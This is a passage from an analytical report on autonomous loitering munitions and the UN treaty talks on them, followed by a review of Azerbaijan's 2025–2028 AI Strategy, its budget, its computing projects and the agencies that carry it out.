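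Bode and Watts conclude that states need a binding treaty that requires a person to assess each attack in real time and limits how long and over what area these weapons can operate. They also propose banning autonomous attacks on people and the use of machine learning to select targets, and keeping autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas.

The claim that control is weakening is the hardest part to support. Bode and Watts themselves say that public data are too thin to establish how much control operators have. The history of IAI's weapons is also partly evidence against the claim. The Harpy could attack on its own in the 1980s, while the Harop, unveiled in 2009, added a camera and a data link that let a person choose the target. IAI later developed a data link for the Harpy as well. The Mini Harpy, from 2019, can work either way, so there is no steady trend toward more or less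 human control.

The case for rules can be made without that claim. If a crew can switch the same munition between human approval and autonomous attack, and nobody outside can tell which they used, states have a reason to agree on limits before the practice spreads. But that secrecy would also make a treaty difficult to verify. Bode and Watts also ask states to publish more about how operators are trained and how they control these weapons. Without that information, a ban would rest largely on trust.

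Defenders of current practice reply that an operator approves each strike. Manufacturers describe most loitering munitions this way, and what is known about Karabakh is consistent with it. How much of a safeguard that approval provides depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to react. The War Zone gave a speed of more than 400 kilometres an hour for one Harop dive, which would cover the last kilometre in about nine seconds or less. That may be enough time to break off an attack on a vehicle the operator has watched for ten minutes, but it is very little time to identify an unfamiliar one.

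Another reply is that the existing law of war is enough. It already requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia's delegate made this argument in the UN General Assembly First Committee in 2023, when he explained a vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons by saying that states should faithfully apply their existing obligations. The United States also voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

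This reply is right that an unlawful strike in Karabakh would have been unlawful with or without autonomy. Existing law gives much less guidance on how far a commander may rely on a sensor to pick the particular target, and the proposed treaty would regulate that reliance.

### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands has led the drafting since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, and a year later more than 70 had, according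 to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 5 September 2026 the experts agreed a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems and sets out general principles, but imposes no legal obligations. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Vesti.az, citing Reuters, reported that the United States and Russia wanted states to set the rules mainly at national level. The United States also sought looser wording on how involved a person must be in the decision to use such a weapon.

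The convention's review conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

On the last night, the dispute was over a few words in the draft. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. This account comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but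 news agencies reported the same outcome.

The parties now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The parties gained a deadline, but the campaigners have the better case on substance because any of the states that weakened the text in November can block a binding instrument in 2028.

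The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. Its 2024 resolution led to consultations that 96 states attended in May 2025. The next resolution encouraged further exchanges but didn't require them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### Azerbaijan's position

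Azerbaijan has stayed largely outside these talks. It was not a party to the convention in 2021, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, and there is no sign that it has joined since. A new protocol would not bind Azerbaijan unless it joined, but could still affect it through its suppliers Israel and Turkey, which are both parties to the convention. However, Israel, where the Harop is made, is among the states resisting binding rules.

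Azerbaijan's voting record on autonomous weapons reveals little. It cast no recorded vote on the resolution of December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). A year later it was one of nine members that didn't vote, while 166 voted in favour, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The record doesn't distinguish a deliberate refusal to vote from an absence. Armenia voted in favour both times and co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, which Azerbaijan did not. That resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Azerbaijan's votes in 2025 and 2026 remain unconfirmed.

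Azerbaijan came closest to stating a position on autonomous weapons in a speech to the UN Disarmament Commission on 8 April 2025, published as the Permanent Mission of Azerbaijan to the UN's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2025). The delegation named autonomous weapon systems among the technologies that affect global security. It stressed that states may use new technologies for self-defence, including for "rapid decision-making", and that they must comply with humanitarian law. As a concrete example, it gave a civilian use of AI, mapping minefields. The speech doesn't mention human control or take a side on a treaty, and no Azerbaijani statement that does either has been found.

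## The AI Strategy, the agency behind it and the COP29 digital declaration

Azerbaijan's civilian AI programme started from a low base. When Aliyev approved the AI Strategy in March 2025, the country ranked 78th of 83 in one global AI index and 111th of 188 in another. None of the big cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, had a presence there, and experienced data specialists were scarce. These details come from the strategy's own analysis (President of Azerbaijan, *“Azərbaycan Respublikasının 2025–2028-ci illər üçün süni intellekt Strategiyası”nın təsdiq edilməsi haqqında*, 2025).

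### What the strategy orders

The Cabinet of Ministers coordinates the work and reports to the president once a year. A state body, the Center for Analysis of Economic Reforms and Communication (CAERC), monitors progress on the Cabinet's behalf. The strategy gives no total cost, but funding is to come from the state budget, public-private partnerships and any other source the law allows.

Its measures fall under four priorities. Under the governance priority, the government must choose priority sectors, name a responsible body for each, adopt legal acts on responsible and ethical AI by the end of 2027, and prepare at least three state standards. It must also approve rules for protecting personal data in AI systems.

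The second priority is data and infrastructure. The digital ministry is to buy graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and install them in data centres. It also has to collect large amounts of Azerbaijani text, use it to build language models and try the technology in five public services.

The strategy's skills targets include 500 engineers, 500 officials who complete a course called "AI for managers", and 10,000 users for an online learning platform. A new AI Academy is also supposed to partner with at least two of the world's ten top-ranked universities, which looks like the hardest target.

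The last priority is business. At least 50 firms should get subsidised loans, and the government wants at least three pilot projects in the priority sectors.

Nearly all of these targets count activities. The government could meet every one without showing that AI had made a public service faster or more accurate. The strategy also doesn't define how much training makes someone an AI engineer, so the 500 could be graduates of a full degree or a short course.

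### Deadlines, sectors and money

The Cabinet of Ministers of Azerbaijan's *“Azərbaycan Respublikasının 2025–2028-ci illər üçün süni intellekt Strategiyası”nın təsdiq edilməsi haqqında* set the first deadlines on 28 April 2025. The Ministry of Digital Development and Transport had until 1 July 2026 to propose the priority sectors. It has until 1 July 2027 to propose the rules on ethics and personal data, which leaves six months to adopt them on schedule.

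The same order created a detailed reporting system. Agencies enter their progress in a database every month and their spending every quarter, and CAERC sends the Cabinet a report by 28 February each year. A working group of deputy heads meets at least twice a year. But the order doesn't require the government to publish any of this, and no annual report has been found.

On 21 July 2026 the Cabinet approved 11 priority sectors, listed in the Cabinet of Ministers of Azerbaijan's *Süni intellektin inkişafı üçün milli prioritet sektorların və müvafiq sektor üzrə məsul* (2026). They are:

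- courts
- energy
- telecommunications, transport and logistics
- tax, industry, trade and property
- agriculture
- education
- health
- customs
- state security
- information security in the public sector
- financial markets

The list of sectors met the strategy's 2026 deadline, but by then more than a third of the strategy's term had passed, and agencies could not write their sector plans without the list.

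The strategy's known budget is small. Sultanli (2025) reported in *5 million AZN will be allocated to the artificial intelligence sector* that the draft budget for 2026 gave the digital ministry 5 million manat (about $2.9 million) to carry out the strategy. The budget law, the Milli Majlis' *Azərbaycan Respublikasının 2026-cı il dövlət büdcəsi haqqında*, sets total state spending for the year at 41.7 billion manat. Defence and national security get 8.7 billion of that, about 1,700 times the AI allocation.

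Azerbaijan spends more on AI than the 5 million manat, because other agencies and state companies can pay for their own projects. The main text of the budget law has no separate line for AI, so it doesn't confirm the allocation. Baku Research Institute (2025) criticises parliament for publishing only the draft budget law during its debates, although parliament is required to disclose all budget information. Outsiders therefore have difficulty tracking a sum this small.

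### Computing power

The most tangible result so far is a supercomputer centre run by AzInTelecom, a company in the AZCON holding group. It uses Nvidia H200 processors, and the state news agency AZERTAC describes the centre as a step in carrying out the AI Strategy. By April 2026 its users included the Ministry of Agriculture, the National Artificial Intelligence Center and ABB, according to Trend's *AzInTelecom expands use of its supercomputer infrastructure* (2026).

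The government still considers the country's computing power inadequate and plans a National Supercomputer Center, which start-ups and research organisations would share under a quota system. Azernews' *Azerbaijan plans major step in digital development with Supercomputer Center* gives 2026 as the date for setting it up, and JAMnews' *What could Azerbaijan's planned National Supercomputing Centre deliver?* reports that AzInTelecom will help develop it. There is no sign that it had opened by early December. In late October, the presidential aide Hikmet Hajiyev still described national AI infrastructure as something Azerbaijan was building, according to Azernews' *Hajiyev* (2026).

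Officials are also seeking much larger foreign projects. In March 2026 Azerbaijan was in talks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft about an AI centre, according to Report's *Samaddin Asadov* (2026). In August the digital ministry discussed a computing platform in Baku with CITIC, a Chinese state-owned conglomerate. Azernews' *Azerbaijan, China’s CITIC Group discuss $1.5 billion-scale AI computing platform* (2026) puts its scale at roughly 500 times the strategy's allocation for the year. No signed contract for either project is publicly known.

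### The Digital Development Council and the Action Plan

Aliyev reorganised the programme in February 2026. At a meeting on 11 February he told every ministry to put a deputy head in charge of digitalisation, AI and cybersecurity, according to ict.az's *Ilham Aliyev chaired meeting dedicated to the Unified Action Plan* (2026). His *Decree of the President of the Republic of Azerbaijan on some measures* (2026) created the Digital Development Council on 27 February. Aliyev's wife, First Vice-President Mehriban Aliyeva, chairs the council. Its members are three presidential aides, five ministers and the heads of the central bank and the State Oil Fund.

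The same day, he approved the Action Plan for 2026–2028 in a separate presidential order. The government is more candid in its analysis there than in the AI Strategy, acknowledging that agencies duplicate each other's digital projects, that state data are often incomplete or wrong, and that it lacks good ways to measure results. Azerbaijan exported $110 million of information technology services in 2024, compared with Kazakhstan's $882 million and Uzbekistan's $620 million.

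The plan repeats the strategy's aims for computing and Azerbaijani language models and adds new ones, including a testing regime for new AI products and a legal basis for self-driving vehicles. Each agency will also get an "artificial intelligence index" and a target for how much of its work it automates. An agency could automate more of its work without making better decisions, so the index's usefulness depends largely on what else it measures. The method for a separate national AI readiness index is due by June 2027, according to Report's *Azerbaijan to develop national AI Readiness Index* (2026).

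The Action Plan has weaker independent oversight than the AI Strategy. CAERC evaluates both, but the digital ministry commissions the evaluation of the Action Plan. The ministry also carries out much of that plan and serves as the Council's secretariat.

One measure in the cybersecurity chapter could affect free expression. It requires stronger action against banned information on the internet and the use of AI to detect such information automatically. It doesn't specify which kinds of content the systems will detect, or mention human review or a right of appeal. Officials could use the same software to find fraud or political criticism, depending on what the law bans and how they apply it.

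At the Council's first meeting, on 29 June 2026, Digital Development Minister Rashad Nabiyev said the plan contained 58 initiatives. The ministry had prepared roadmaps with 40 state institutions, and 13 of these had been approved or were close to approval. Nabiyev also said a virtual assistant for citizens was already in service, according to ict.az's *First meeting of Digital Development Council held under chairmanship of First Vice-President* (2026).

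### Results against targets

The table compares the strategy's main targets with the results known by early December 2026.

| Target | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| List of priority sectors | 2026 | Approved in July 2026 |
| Legal acts on responsible and ethical AI | 2027 | Proposals due by 1 July 2027 |
| Three state standards | 2028 | None known |
| Graphics processors in data centres | 2028 | AzInTelecom's centre in use by April 2026 |
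| Language technology in five public services | 2028 | One virtual assistant in service |
| 500 engineers | 2027 or 2028 | No count known |
| 500 officials trained | 2027 or 2028 | No count known |
| Subsidised loans for 50 businesses | 2028 | No count known |

The gaps mean that nobody outside the government can tell whether the training and loan programmes are on course. Most of the deadlines are still ahead, so the gaps don't show that the strategy is failing.

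Officials cite Azerbaijan's rise in the Government AI Readiness Index as a sign of progress. The country rose from 111th to 70th in the 2025 index, and its score increased from 39.92 to 48.96, according to Report's *Azerbaijan climbs 41 positions in Government AI Readiness Index* (2026). CAERC's *Azerbaijan is strengthening its position in global assessments* gives its rank as 69th.

The comparison with 2024 is unreliable because the index now measures something different. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile it for the consultancy Oxford Insights, explain that earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new edition measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, using a new set of 69 indicators. Some of Azerbaijan's rise may therefore come from the new method, and some may come from having a strategy, since a clear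 national policy counts towards the score. The strategy's drafters expected it to help the country climb the rankings.

CAERC also reports that Azerbaijan's governance score rose from 50 to 60 and its infrastructure score from 46.21 to 51.45. But Report published the lower figures on 5 January 2026 for the same 2025 index. Oxford Insights replaced its December report with a new version later that month or shortly before, so CAERC almost certainly presented the differences between two versions of one index as a year's improvement.

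### The Innovation and Digital Development Agency

The IDDA, which works under the digital ministry, carries out much of the state's digital policy. Most of its reported work is general e-government. Its "MyGov" public services platform passed 2 million users in 2025, and they used digital documents 2.6 million times that year, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Transport of Azerbaijan's *IDDA Holds Press Conference on 2025 Results*. The agency also supports start-ups, registers companies at a technology park and oversees some nuclear research.

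More than 500 people improved their skills in "modern technologies" through its programmes that year. The ministry doesn't say how many of them studied AI, so they can't be equated with the strategy's 500 engineers. Its Azerbaijan Cybersecurity Center has trained another 200 graduates.

The agency's AI work is newer. The agency uses AzInTelecom's supercomputer, and in July 2026 it signed a memorandum with Polygraf AI, a start-up founded by the Azerbaijani entrepreneur Yagub Rahimov. According to Vesti.az, they plan a centre in Baku that would serve Central Asia and the Middle East, with pilot projects in areas such as data protection and detecting fake content. The memorandum sets out intentions, and no results are known yet.

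The IDDA also hosted a meeting in July 2026 at which officials from the Defence Ministry and the digital ministry discussed AI, digitalisation, cybersecurity and innovation. The Ministry of Defense of Azerbaijan's *Ministry of Defense and Ministry of Digital Development and Transport discuss cooperation* (2026) adds that the Cybersecurity Center regularly trains the Defence Ministry's staff, and describes courses in information security and cybersecurity. It does not mention drones or any joint AI project.

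### Where defence appears in the programme

The AI Strategy mentions defence once, in a list of fields that AI will seriously change. It doesn't name the Defence Ministry or any arms manufacturer among the bodies that carry out its measures. Several measures also involve unnamed "relevant state bodies", which could include the Defence Ministry, but none has a stated military purpose. Defence isn't one of the 11 priority sectors, and the defence minister doesn't sit on the Digital Development Council.

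Security has a larger place in the strategy. The State Security Service, Azerbaijan's domestic intelligence agency, helps carry out several of the strategy's measures and is responsible for the state security sector. The strategy proposes wider use of AI against disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Aliyev said in February 2026 that Azerbaijan had suffered an "orchestrated and aggressive cyberattack" the year before.

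The Action Plan instructs all central government bodies to carry out its measures, which brings the Defence Ministry somewhat closer to the programme. The July meeting fits that instruction, and the ministry itself linked the cooperation to the plan. Nabiyev also told the Council about an "Azerbaijan Resilience Cluster" for companies that strengthen "technological sovereignty". That description could cover defence firms, but he named no members.

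### The Declaration on Green Digital Action

Azerbaijan hosted COP29, the UN climate conference, in Baku in November 2024, four months before Aliyev approved the AI Strategy. The Declaration on Green Digital Action, presented there, covers both using digital technology against climate change and reducing the technology's own environmental impact. Governments and companies that endorse it take on no legal obligation.

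Azerbaijan's later AI policy reflects little of the COP29 digital declaration, which neither the AI Strategy nor the Action Plan mentions. The strategy lists high energy costs among the problems of AI worldwide and points to green technology in Sweden and Denmark, but none of its measures deals with energy. The Action Plan refers to growing demand for energy efficiency and "sustainable computing", but its AI measures set no limits or targets for data centres' electricity use.

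Aliyev presents energy mainly as a way to attract investors. In his February speech he said Azerbaijan had at least 2,000 megawatts of unused generating capacity, about a fifth of its total, and called this a precondition for AI and data centres. The capacity includes gas, hydroelectric, solar and wind plants, and he didn't say which plants would power the data centres. If gas plants do, the AI programme will add to the emissions the declaration is meant to reduce. Aliyev expects renewable capacity to grow, but he also plans to export some of the country's electricity through "green energy cables".
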